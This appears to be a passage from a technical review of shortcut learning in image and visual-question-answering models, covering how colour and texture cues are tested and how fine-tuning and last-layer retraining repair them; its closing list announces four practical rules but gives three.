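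Existing results do not clearly favour one account. NS-VQA hardly used colour in *Super-CLEVR*, where colour predicted the vehicle only loosely, which is consistent with every account. Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a network can prefer an easy cue to a harder but more reliable one fits the availability account directly. It fits the compression account only if the training set was too small for the harder rule's accuracy to make up for its complexity.

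Most of these theories also assume that the colour class can be read from a single number, which is not true of CoGenT's palettes. Jarvers and Neumann's networks followed colour under a rule like CoGenT's, so the preference does not require colour to be a linear cue, but LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof does not cover nonlinear cues. TbD's errors were much worse for shape than for colour. The theories fit that direction, because a network learning to name colours had no comparable shortcut.

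### What changes in pretrained networks

Most of the proofs assume that training starts from small random weights, so a cue's availability depends mainly on the raw input. A pretrained network already has features for edges, textures and objects, and these may make shape much easier to use. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* notes that training data and image augmentation can strongly affect whether a network favours shape or texture.

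Pretraining changes how available different features are, but availability still affects which ones a network uses. Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The network relied more on the bird when they enlarged the bird or removed parts of the background. This training fits a linear classifier to fixed features, so the analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues may apply here better than theories of learning from scratch.

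Kernel theories also assume that a network's internal features hardly change during training, which is often untrue when developers fine-tune a whole network. Starvation may also mean something different in a pretrained network. If the network already encodes shape, training it further on data where colour predicts the label may leave the shape information in place while the final layer learns not to use it. Retraining the final layer could then be enough to make the network use shape again, whereas a network that never learned shape would need new features.

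The theories fit large vision-language models even less well, because these models learn from many kinds of images and text in which a given colour appears with many shapes, rather than from two classes and one fixed correlation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in their data, rather than simple patterns as such. If so, a model's preference for colour or shape would depend heavily on its training data, and the parameter counts and pixel variances measured on small datasets would predict it poorly.

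## Removing or changing colour to test whether a model relies on it

The theories give reasons to expect a preference for colour, but a developer needs to know whether a particular trained network relies on it. The obvious test is to remove or change the colour and see whether the answers change. Researchers do this in three ways, which are easy to confuse because two of them use greyscale images.

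### Three procedures

*Greyscale at test time* measures how much a trained network relies on colour. The tester measures the network's accuracy on a set of colour images, then on the same images converted to greyscale. Because the network was not trained on greyscale images, it may do worse merely because they are unfamiliar. The control is a second network of the same design for which colour was useless in training. For CoGenT, that could be a network trained on ordinary CLEVR. If the control loses 10 points of accuracy on greyscale images and the network from condition A loses 40, roughly 30 of the 40 points reflect reliance on colour.

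In CoGenT's condition A, gray is one of the cube colours. Converting a scene to greyscale makes every object look gray, so a network that has learned "round means sphere, otherwise go by colour" will probably call every cylinder a cube. If the three shapes are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100% to 67%, and all its errors are on cylinders. A tester who looked only at cubes would find no errors and might conclude that the network ignores colour, so it is important to report accuracy for each shape separately.

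*Greyscale in training and testing* checks whether the rest of the image contains enough information for the task. The researcher trains and tests a new network on greyscale images, so the test images look like the ones it learned from. The result does not show what the original network relied on. For example, Jarvers and Neumann's VGG-19 relied on colour even though it could learn the same shapes from grey images.

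This procedure needs two controls. One is an otherwise identical network trained on the colour images, which the greyscale version of NS-VQA lacks. The other is a set of test images in which the remaining cues, such as size, no longer predict the label.

*Recolouring one object* while keeping everything else the same measures the effect of colour on a single prediction. This is easiest with rendered images. The CLEVR image generator can save each scene as a file for Blender, the 3D software that renders the images. The objects' materials accept any colour, so a researcher can open a saved scene, turn one brown cube red and render it again. Generating the scene again from scratch would give a different picture, because the program shifts the camera and lights slightly at random, as its documentation, *CLEVR Image Generation*, explains.

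The control here is a colour change that should not matter even to a network with the shortcut. In condition A, brown and blue are both cube colours, while red is a cylinder colour. A network that goes by palette will still call the cube a cube when it turns blue, but will call it a cylinder when it turns red. A network that is merely unstable may change its answer in either case. A suitable measure is

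palette effect = share of labels that change when the new colour is from the other palette − share that change when it is from the same palette.

If 90% of labels change in the first case and 5% in the second, the palette effect is 85 points.

Photographs have no scene file in which to change an object's colour, so the researcher has to outline the object and edit its pixels, which can leave visible traces. Repeating the edit with the original colour shows how much those traces affect the model's output.

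### Greyscale images still contain some colour information

Conversion to greyscale replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one brightness value, usually

brightness = 0.299*R* + 0.587*G* + 0.114*B*.

Removing colour makes two colours indistinguishable only if they have the same brightness. CLEVR's generator stores its colours as values from 0 to 255, most of them adapted from Wad's Optimum 16 Color Palette. The table applies the formula to that palette's values.

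| Colour | R, G, B | Brightness | Shape in A, besides spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 255, 238, 51 | 222 | Cube |
| Cyan | 41, 208, 208 | 158 | Cylinder |
| Gray | 87, 87, 87 | 87 | Cube |
| Brown | 129, 74, 25 | 85 | Cube |
| Purple | 129, 38, 192 | 83 | Cylinder |
| Blue | 42, 75, 215 | 81 | Cube |
| Red | 173, 35, 35 | 76 | Cylinder |
| Green | 29, 105, 20 | 73 | Cylinder |

Six of the colours lie within 15 brightness levels of one another. Light and shadow probably change an object's brightness by more than that, so a network would struggle to distinguish these six in a rendered scene. Yellow and cyan are much brighter and should often remain recognisable.

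Part of the shortcut therefore survives in greyscale. If each shape takes its colours equally often, a quarter of the cubes in condition A are yellow and a quarter of the cylinders are cyan. A network trained on greyscale images could learn to recognise spheres by their geometry, then call the very bright objects among the rest cubes and the fairly bright ones cylinders, using geometry only for the others. It would name every shape correctly in A but only 83% in B, which has yellow cylinders and cyan cubes instead.

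The greyscale version of NS-VQA seems to have made little use of this. If the colour version got nearly all cubes and cylinders in B wrong, those errors lowered its score by 36 points. Errors on a quarter of those objects should then lower the score by around nine points, but the greyscale system that Yi and colleagues built scored only 1.2 points lower in B than in A. Its shape network must have recognised most yellow and cyan objects by their geometry too.

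A cleaner test would skip the conversion and render every object in gray. The generator has an option that restricts each shape to a list of colours, which is how it produces CoGenT's images. A list containing only gray would remove differences in brightness as well as colour.

### Pitting texture against shape

The best-known experiment of this kind tested texture instead of colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people with four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They first removed cues from 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories. People and networks recognised greyscale versions about as well as the originals. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line drawings. The researchers noted that the networks may have failed because they had never seen such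 images.

They therefore made images that kept the look of a photograph but contained two conflicting cues. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to combine the object photographs with 48 photographs of textures. This produced 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. All four networks had classified every source photograph correctly, so failure to recognise a source could not explain a wrong answer.

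The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People nearly always called the cat with elephant skin a cat, while the networks usually went by the skin.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%, which shows that the network's design did not force it to use texture. But it classified only 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Some of that loss comes from testing the network on a kind of image it was not trained on, and some presumably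 comes from giving up texture, which is useful evidence in real images. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy on ordinary photographs to 77%.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

The claim that such networks are biased towards texture became widely accepted. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute it and object to three features of the earlier design:

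- The repainted textures brought colours and pieces of outline with them, so an answer that matched the "texture" category might have relied on either.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it a larger area than the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. They used 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a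 second and then chose its category from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design, but the "modern" one was trained for longer and with more varied image distortions. CLIP was trained to match photographs with their captions.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
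|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture but nearly three quarters when the local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 still relied on local shape despite more elaborate training, so training does not fully explain the reliance.

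The contrast between local shape and texture is weakened by the grid of artificial edges that shuffling adds, which could lower a network's accuracy even if the pieces stayed in place. Burgert and colleagues checked this by drawing the grid lines from shuffled images onto unshuffled ones. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with real shuffling, so the lines accounted for about half of its loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% and 35%, so the lines accounted for only a small part of its loss.

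The choice of photographs also affects the results. Most were pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and these probably contain several strong cues. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Local shape still mattered more, but the loss from smoothing texture was nearly twice as large as on the selected photographs.

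### Why the two tests disagree

A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, while a suppression test shows whether it can still classify images correctly when one cue is removed. The same network can get very different results on the two tests. Suppose it gives texture a weight of 3 and shape a weight of 1, and adds up the evidence for each category. On a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" scores 3 and "cat" scores 1, so the network always follows texture. On a cat whose texture has been smoothed away, "cat" still scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so the network always answers correctly. The conflict test gives a shape share of 0%, but the suppression test finds no reliance on texture.

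Neither result is wrong. The conflict test is more relevant when a cue becomes misleading, as colour does in condition B, while suppression is more informative when a cue may disappear, as when a camera switches to night mode.

Some of the disagreement is also about words. For Geirhos and colleagues, a texture could contain small shapes as long as they repeat, so a picture packed with bottles counted as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. If a network recognises objects by small, distinctive pieces, the first group could call it "biased towards texture" and the second "reliant on local shape". Both sets of results fit a network that uses small pieces of an image more than the overall outline, although the basic ResNet-50 lost 17% of its accuracy when a 3 × 3 shuffle disrupted the outline.

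Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the conflict images. They asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a picture and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have answered by shape in the original experiment partly because they could not tell what the texture was.

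The shape share can also be misleading. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The share can rise when a network gets worse at texture without getting any better at shape.

The set of permitted answers also makes a large difference to the measured preference for shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues converted predictions over 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 categories, and Kim and colleagues argue that restricting the labels can turn a network's second or third choice into its apparent answer. With all labels allowed, convolutional networks matched the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. With restricted labels, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Those averages imply that, for the same networks and images, shape's share of these matches was about 16% with all labels and 40% with restricted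 labels.

Kim and colleagues propose showing each cue by itself. Their images contain either a shape or a texture, from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. Shape and texture get separate scores, based on how high the network ranks the correct label among all the labels. Convolutional networks ranked the correct label first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. This measures how well a network can use each cue, but not which one it follows when they conflict. The two sets also use different categories, which may explain some of the gap.

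They also criticise Burgert and colleagues for relying on ratios and not fully accounting for fine texture. The objection to ratios seems weaker here, because Burgert and colleagues divide a network's accuracy by its accuracy on the original images and report both, so a reader can recover the absolute figures. The objection about texture is harder to dismiss, since Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture visible.

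### What networks lose without colour

Colour mattered least of all the cues for most of the 12 networks in the suppression experiment. Converting the images to greyscale reduced accuracy by 1.3% of its original value for EfficientNet, the least affected network, and by 14.1% for MobileNetV3, the most affected. People lost 0.1%. The networks were given greyscale images only at test time, so some of the loss may be due to the images being unfamiliar. This would affect networks trained with random colour changes less, so the differences between networks don't only reflect how much they rely on colour.

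An average across classes can hide differences between them. When Burgert and colleagues looked at each ImageNet class separately, they found that removing colour reduced accuracy at least as much as removing texture for more than a fifth of the classes. Reliance on colour was unusually strong for sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots. Colour does not obviously identify a ladle, so classes like these would be good places to look for a shortcut.

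They then compared photographs with medical and aerial images, using a ResNet-50 for each dataset. To make datasets with different numbers of classes comparable, they calculated

relative accuracy = (accuracy without the cue − chance) / (original accuracy − chance),

so that 1 means no loss and 0 means that the network is guessing.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on other everyday photographs, such as pictures of pets and flowers, lost little performance when the images were converted to greyscale. Networks trained from scratch on the same photographs lost more. Networks for medical images lost a great deal on most datasets, including images of blood cells, skin and tissue. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already greyscale. Networks for aerial images also lost a noticeable amount.

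The medical and aerial networks in this comparison had no pretraining, which could have exaggerated their reliance on colour. ImageNet pretraining reduced the losses from removing texture or colour in aerial images, by up to 20%, but the overall pattern stayed much the same.

These results do not mean that a network trained in condition A would also do well without colour. In another experiment, Burgert and colleagues suppressed both shape and texture in everyday photographs, leaving little except colour, and the networks lost almost all their accuracy. Colour alone rarely identifies an object in a photograph, whereas in condition A it separates every cube from every cylinder. The small losses on photographs are partly due to how little colour could have helped the network.

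### When colour is real evidence

A model that loses much of its accuracy when colour is removed is not necessarily faulty. Redness is one of the best signs that a tomato is ripe, so a good network for sorting tomatoes by ripeness should do much worse on greyscale images. Forcing it to ignore colour would make it less accurate on ordinary images too.

The same applies to recolouring. Turning a green tomato red in an image should change the answer of a network that judges ripeness, but not of one that names the fruit. Both tests measure an effect of colour, and the task determines whether that effect is an error. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly notes that the background becomes the relevant feature if the task is to classify pictures of birds by habitat.

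Burgert and colleagues attribute the losses on medical images to the diagnostic value of colour in fields such as dermatology. That is plausible, but the losses alone cannot prove it. Laboratories stain tissue before photographing it, and the shade can vary between laboratories. If one laboratory supplied most of the images of diseased tissue, a network could learn its shade as a sign of disease. Converting the images to greyscale would lower that network's accuracy too. Telling the two cases apart requires test images in which the shade of the stain varies but the diagnosis stays the same.

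In aerial images, green may correctly indicate a field in summer, but a network that depends on it could fail after the harvest. Winter images with the same labels are a more useful test than images without colour, because removing colour would penalise legitimate uses of it as well as illegitimate ones.

### When removing colour changes nothing

A network that does equally well without colour may have switched to another shortcut, such as texture, which greyscale images keep. In an early test by Geirhos and colleagues, networks recognised greyscale photographs about as well as coloured ones, but the same networks followed texture more often than shape on images where the two conflicted. The greyscale result alone therefore could not show that they relied on shape.

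The danger is greater when researchers train a new network without colour. In experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, networks trained this way relied mainly on scale instead.

Networks trained from scratch on photographs show a similar substitution. In several of Burgert and colleagues' datasets, these networks kept more accuracy than fine-tuned ones when images were cut into many pieces and shuffled, apparently because they used texture or colour once the shapes were unrecognisable. The effect was clearest for flowers, whose petals keep their colour however many pieces the picture is cut into. The accuracy lost by removing one cue therefore depends on how well the remaining cues can replace it.

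A network that depends heavily on colour can still pass a greyscale test if grey is not one of the colours it associates with a shape. Suppose all the cubes in the training images are blue or brown, all the cylinders are red or green, and nothing is grey. A recogniser that gives colour three times as much weight as shape may get no colour evidence for either shape from a greyscale image, so the weaker shape signal is enough to identify the object. The same recogniser will still call a brown cylinder a cube. A developer who sees no drop in accuracy on greyscale images should also test objects recoloured with the other shape's colours.

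Removing two cues together can show whether a network relies on one when the other is missing. Suppose the cubes in a training set are mostly large as well as blue or brown, and the network still recognises shapes when either colour or size is removed. If it fails when both are removed, it was using each cue in the other's absence and had learned little geometry. A researcher could check this with CLEVR's generator by rendering small gray cubes and large gray cylinders, so that colour is uninformative and size suggests the wrong shape.

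## Retraining on a few labelled examples from the new setting

A developer who finds a colour shortcut can collect labelled images from the setting where the model will work and train the model further on them. This is called *fine-tuning*, and the new labels are *target-domain labels*, usually from condition B in CoGenT. If a few thousand of them bring accuracy in B close to accuracy in A, the model could learn what it lacked from relatively little extra data.

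The recovery does not show what the model lacked. The model may have already represented shape but given it too little weight, or it may have learned shape from the new images. It may also have learned nothing about shape and only reversed its colour rule, as NS-VQA did after fine-tuning on B alone.

### Accuracy in both conditions after fine-tuning

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), which introduced IEP, set the procedure that later papers followed. Its researchers trained models in condition A, fine-tuned them on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from B, and tested them in both conditions. The labels were answers to the questions, and IEP received no programs during fine-tuning. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) followed the same steps in *FiLM*, as did *Transparency by Design* with TbD. Marois, Jayram and colleagues (2018) used the same procedure in *On transfer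 learning using a MAC model variant*, with their own version of MAC and a simplified version, S-MAC.

The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning and the change from the same model's accuracy before it. The question-only model never sees the image.

| Model | A | B | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 51.5% | 54.9% | −3.7 | +4.0 |
| Early attention model | 75.7% | 75.8% | −4.6 | +7.1 |
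| IEP | 76.1% | 92.7% | −20.5 | +19.0 |
| FiLM | 80.8% | 96.9% | −17.5 | +21.3 |
| TbD | 96.9% | 96.3% | −1.9 | +20.9 |
| MAC | 92.1% | 95.6% | −4.8 | +16.1 |
| S-MAC | 91.2% | 94.6% | −4.7 | +15.8 |

FiLM scored 81.1% in A and again 96.9% in B when it used the method that recombines its settings for other questions. Perez and colleagues found that this method produced almost the same settings as the ordinary one after fine-tuning, so it no longer made much difference.

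The question-only model gained four points in B without any image input, so it can only have learned which answers are more common there, for example that a cube is more likely to be red than blue. A few points of the other models' gains could have the same source.

A model that only reversed its colour rule during fine-tuning should now do about as badly in A as it used to do in B. IEP comes close to this, with 76.1% in A after fine-tuning and 73.7% in B before it. FiLM is a little further off, at 80.8% and 75.6%. TbD scores 96.9% in A, far above its old 75.4% in B, so it must have learned something that works for both palettes.

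### Forgetting

*Forgetting* is the loss of accuracy on the original data. The fine-tuning objective measures errors only on images from B, so it doesn't prevent changes that improve accuracy on B but reduce it on A. Perez and colleagues use the common term "catastrophic forgetting" for FiLM's drop in accuracy on A.

Both a reversed colour rule and overfitting to a small training set can lower accuracy in A. An experiment by Marois and colleagues helps to separate the two causes. They took an S-MAC trained on ordinary CLEVR, which had no colour shortcut to reverse, and fine-tuned it on the 30,000 questions from B for ten epochs. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.1% in A and from 95.6% to 93.0% in B, even though B was the condition it had just trained on. It scored 97.7% on the fine-tuning questions themselves.

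This model lost 3.4 points in condition A, while the S-MAC that had trained in condition A lost 4.7. Most of the second model's loss can therefore be explained without a reversed shortcut. FiLM and IEP lost 17 to 21 points, which is much too large a loss to be explained by overfitting of this size.

TbD kept most of its overall accuracy in A, but it did forget some of what it knew about shape. After fine-tuning, *Transparency by Design* gives these probabilities of identifying an attribute:

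| Attribute | Pair from A | Pair from B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Colour | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The figure for shapes in pairs from A fell from 0.90 to 0.77 after fine-tuning, while accuracy on whole questions in A fell by only two points. The paper concludes that fine-tuning fixed the entanglement of shape with colour. The near-equal figures for the two kinds of pair support this, but fine-tuning also made the model worse at recognising familiar objects.

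It is unclear why TbD forgot less than IEP. TbD's modules were trained with correct programs, while IEP kept generating its own during fine-tuning, so some of IEP's loss could come from worse programs. That can't be the whole explanation, since FiLM uses no programs and lost almost as much as IEP.

Jayram, Marois and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer Learning in Visual and Relational Reasoning*, fine-tuned another model, SAMNet, with a single pass over 30,000 samples from B. SAMNet still lost accuracy on A, as did every model they compared, though SAMNet and TbD lost less than FiLM and IEP. Jayram and colleagues concluded that the representations of colour and shape were still not fully separate.

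### Which images the researchers used

The differences between these models are less certain than the precise scores make them seem. Marois and colleagues complained that the earlier papers did not make their data splits clear, and that the published scores may come from different test sets. CoGenT has no training set for condition B, and the answers to its test questions are not public, so researchers who want labels from B have to take them from the validation set or render new images.

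Perez and colleagues fine-tuned FiLM on 30,000 validation questions from B and tested it on the other 120,000. IEP's developers had helped create the dataset, so they may have rendered extra images and used the private test answers. *Transparency by Design* does not report where its fine-tuning or test questions came from. Marois and colleagues had to guess at several of these choices and marked their guesses with question marks.

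Each validation image comes with about ten questions. A careful split puts all of an image's questions in either fine-tuning or testing. Splitting by question instead can put the same scenes in both, and a model could then score well by remembering them.

### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

Perez and colleagues varied the number of questions from B and measured FiLM's accuracy at each step. FiLM needed only a third as much data to match the previous best score, which was IEP's 92.7%. Three points on its curve are therefore roughly:

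| Questions from B | FiLM's accuracy in B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.6% |
| 10,000 | 93% |
| 30,000 | 96.9% |

The first 10,000 questions added about 17 points and the next 20,000 added four. IEP also learned the new pairs from about 10,000 questions on 1,000 images. Its developers thought its modules let it quickly learn a new meaning for a word such as "red". FiLM has no modules and learned at least as fast, which makes that explanation less convincing.

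A network that is replacing one colour rule with another would also be likely to show a steep curve in B, since the new rule is as simple as the old one. Plotting the same curve for condition A would distinguish the two cases. If accuracy in A falls as accuracy in B rises, the network is probably swapping colour rules.

### Testing whether the network already encoded shape

A linear classifier trained on frozen features, like Hermann and Lampinen's decoder, can show whether the features already encoded shape, because the frozen network cannot learn anything new. For a recogniser trained in condition A, the decoder would have to tell cubes from cylinders when both shapes appear equally often in each of the eight colours. The researcher should also run the test on a comparison network that had no reason to learn this distinction, because its features can still happen to separate cubes from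 cylinders.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a test of this kind on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, which determined the correct label, showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. In one version, the top half also predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on that version had a *worst-group accuracy* of 0%, meaning they got every image wrong in at least one combination of top and bottom.

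A linear classifier trained on the frozen features nevertheless recognised the 7s and 9s with 99% accuracy, and it also did well on the clothes. For comparison, the researchers used a network trained only to recognise the 0s and 1s, whose features gave 92.5% accuracy on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. The original network did clearly better only on the 7s and 9s. High accuracy on the clothes was therefore no evidence that the original network had learned anything about clothes, because features for recognising digits worked about as well.

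When the top half predicted the label in 95% or 99% of images instead of all, the original network beat the comparison on all three tasks. A few exceptions to the shortcut were apparently enough for the network to learn the intended feature as well. Condition A has no such exceptions among its cubes and cylinders, so it is closer to the less reassuring case, where the top half always predicted the label.

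TbD and IEP both use features from a ResNet-101 that their developers never trained on CLEVR. TbD scored over 96% in both conditions after fine-tuning, so these fixed features must have contained enough information to tell cubes from cylinders in any colour. The shortcut was in the layers that TbD's developers trained on top of them. Because those layers are nonlinear, the result does not show that a linear classifier could use the same features to tell the shapes apart.

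### Retraining only the last layer

If a linear classifier can predict shape from the frozen features, it can also replace the network's last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call this *deep feature reweighting*. They train a network as usual, discard its last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

The method balances the data by keeping every image in the smallest group and drawing an equal number at random from each of the others. A penalty on the new last layer's weights discourages the use of unnecessary features. The fit is repeated ten times with different random draws, and the weights are averaged. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that the method assumes ordinary training already represents the relevant features well and independently of one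 another.

Their coloured-digit experiment is the closest to CoGenT. A small network sorted digits into five classes, each usually shown in its own colour during training. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the test colours were random.

| Training images with the usual colour | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
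| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without any link between colour and digit scored 94.5%. A network trained with a perfect link still reached 77.3% after its last layer was replaced, about 17 points lower. It is unclear how much of that 77.3% came from what the network learned about digits, because the researchers report no comparison network here.

A new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background usually matches the bird. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the background is a useful cue when most test images follow the usual pattern. When the original training set contained no birds on the wrong background, the new layer raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%.

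Much of the network's knowledge of birds came from pretraining on ImageNet, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the network learned about birds despite the shortcut. Adding a new last layer to a network trained only on ImageNet gave 88.7%. Without ImageNet pretraining, retraining the last layer gave only 53.9%. The dataset has 4,800 training images, which is too few to learn good features from scratch. On a much larger set of face photographs, the method reached 85.0% without pretraining.

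Reliance on texture was harder to correct. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet images, which raised its shape share from 21% to 34%. Geirhos and colleagues reached 81% by training the whole network on those images. The features evidently contained some unused information about shape, but most of the gain required changing the features too.

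The information may also be present in earlier layers but lost before the last one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained a classifier on selected features from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. So even if shape could not be decoded from the last layer of NS-VQA's recogniser, earlier layers might still encode it.

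LaBonte and Muthukumar's 2026 results fit this pattern. If a network keeps the shortcut in its own group of units, as theirs did when exceptions were common enough, a new last layer could stop using those units. When exceptions are extremely rare, a new last layer would have little to recover.

### Choosing which layers to change

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, asked whether the last layer is always the right one to change. They fine-tuned one block of a network at a time, froze the rest, and compared the result with fine-tuning everything. The best block depended on what had changed in the data:

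| What changed | Best part to fine-tune |
|---|---|
| Image quality, such as blur or noise | First block |
| The kinds of object within a category | Middle block |
| The link between a spurious cue and the label | Last layer |

On corrupted images, fine-tuning only the first block beat fine-tuning the whole network by almost 3% on average. It helped even with one labelled image per class. The advantage shrank with more labels, which suggests that freezing the other layers mainly protects against overfitting.

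Lee and colleagues also showed mathematically how fine-tuning every layer can cause forgetting. When the new images differ from the old ones in only a few respects, changing the first layer of a two-layer network can be enough to handle the differences. If the last layer changes too, it adapts to the few new examples and becomes wrong for old inputs that are missing from the new data.

CoGenT is hard to place in their table. Colour's link to the label changes between A and B, which suggests retraining the last layer, but that helps only if the recogniser already has features for shape. If retraining the last layer works as well as retraining the whole model on the same labels, those features were probably already there.

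### Biases that survive fine-tuning

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether a pretrained network's biases persist after fine-tuning for another task. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network on the altered dataset, and fine-tuned it on datasets without any squares. They then added the square to test images that the network had classified correctly and counted how often its answer became wrong.

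The square still caused errors, and it caused more after retraining only the last layer than after fine-tuning the whole network. When squares were added to the fine-tuning images at random, so that the square no longer predicted anything, fine-tuning the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

A linear model shows how a colour bias can survive fine-tuning. Suppose a model decides whether an object is a cube by adding a colour signal with weight 3 to a shape signal with weight 1. During fine-tuning, each weight changes in proportion to the error times its own signal. If every new object has a colour signal of zero, the weight on colour stays at 3 however long training continues. The model may then classify colourless objects perfectly but still call a brown cylinder a cube. The weight on colour will fall only if the new data contain colours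 that contradict the old rule.

The same thing happened with more natural biases. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned either the last layer or the whole network on equal numbers of old and young women. In both cases, the network was still more likely to call a man old. Some of the bias remained even when they retrained the last layer on a balanced set of men and women.

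Ordinary ImageNet networks had such biases too. A yellow circle made them more likely to predict "tennis ball", and circles still affected their predictions after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with no tennis-ball class. Circles did not have this effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

These results seem to contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that retraining only the last layer was enough. When they retrained every layer from scratch on the small balanced set, worst-group accuracy on the birds was only 35.6%. But Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the existing weights, which keeps most of what the network has learned. They also used a stricter measure, whether the network changes its answer when the irrelevant cue changes. A network can reach 93% accuracy in its worst group and still do this on some images. Retraining the last layer is a good repair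 when labels are scarce, but a developer should test for remaining sensitivity to the cue, for instance by recolouring objects.

### What the labels cost, and how to use them

The CoGenT studies of question-answering models each used 30,000 answers about 3,000 images. Yi and colleagues used labels for every object in 1,000 images, or roughly 6,500 objects. Nobody had to label these images by hand, because CLEVR's generator records the correct answers and attributes. The papers therefore provide little evidence about what the same labels would cost for photographs.

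By a rough estimate, naming shapes takes much less time than answering questions. If a person needs ten seconds to answer a question, 30,000 answers take about 83 hours. If naming a shape takes three seconds, 6,500 shape labels take under six hours, though outlining the objects for a detector would take much longer. Shape labels are also more informative, since many questions can be answered without recognising every shape.

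Retraining the last layer takes little computing by comparison. Once they had computed the features, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained one on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor. To balance the groups, their method needs labels for the spurious cue in each image as well as the correct class. They describe later work that avoids these extra labels by giving more weight to held-back training images on which the model does badly. That would not help in condition A, because every cube and cylinder there follows the colour rule.

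The evidence supports four practical rules:

- **Mix old and new data.** IEP's developers expected that fine-tuning on both conditions would reduce forgetting, and the joint version of NS-VQA later scored at least 99% in both.
- **Test in both settings.** IEP's 92.7% in B looks like a successful repair until one sees its 76.1% in A.
- **Label and score each attribute separately.** TbD's overall accuracy in A hid a 13-point fall in recognising shapes.
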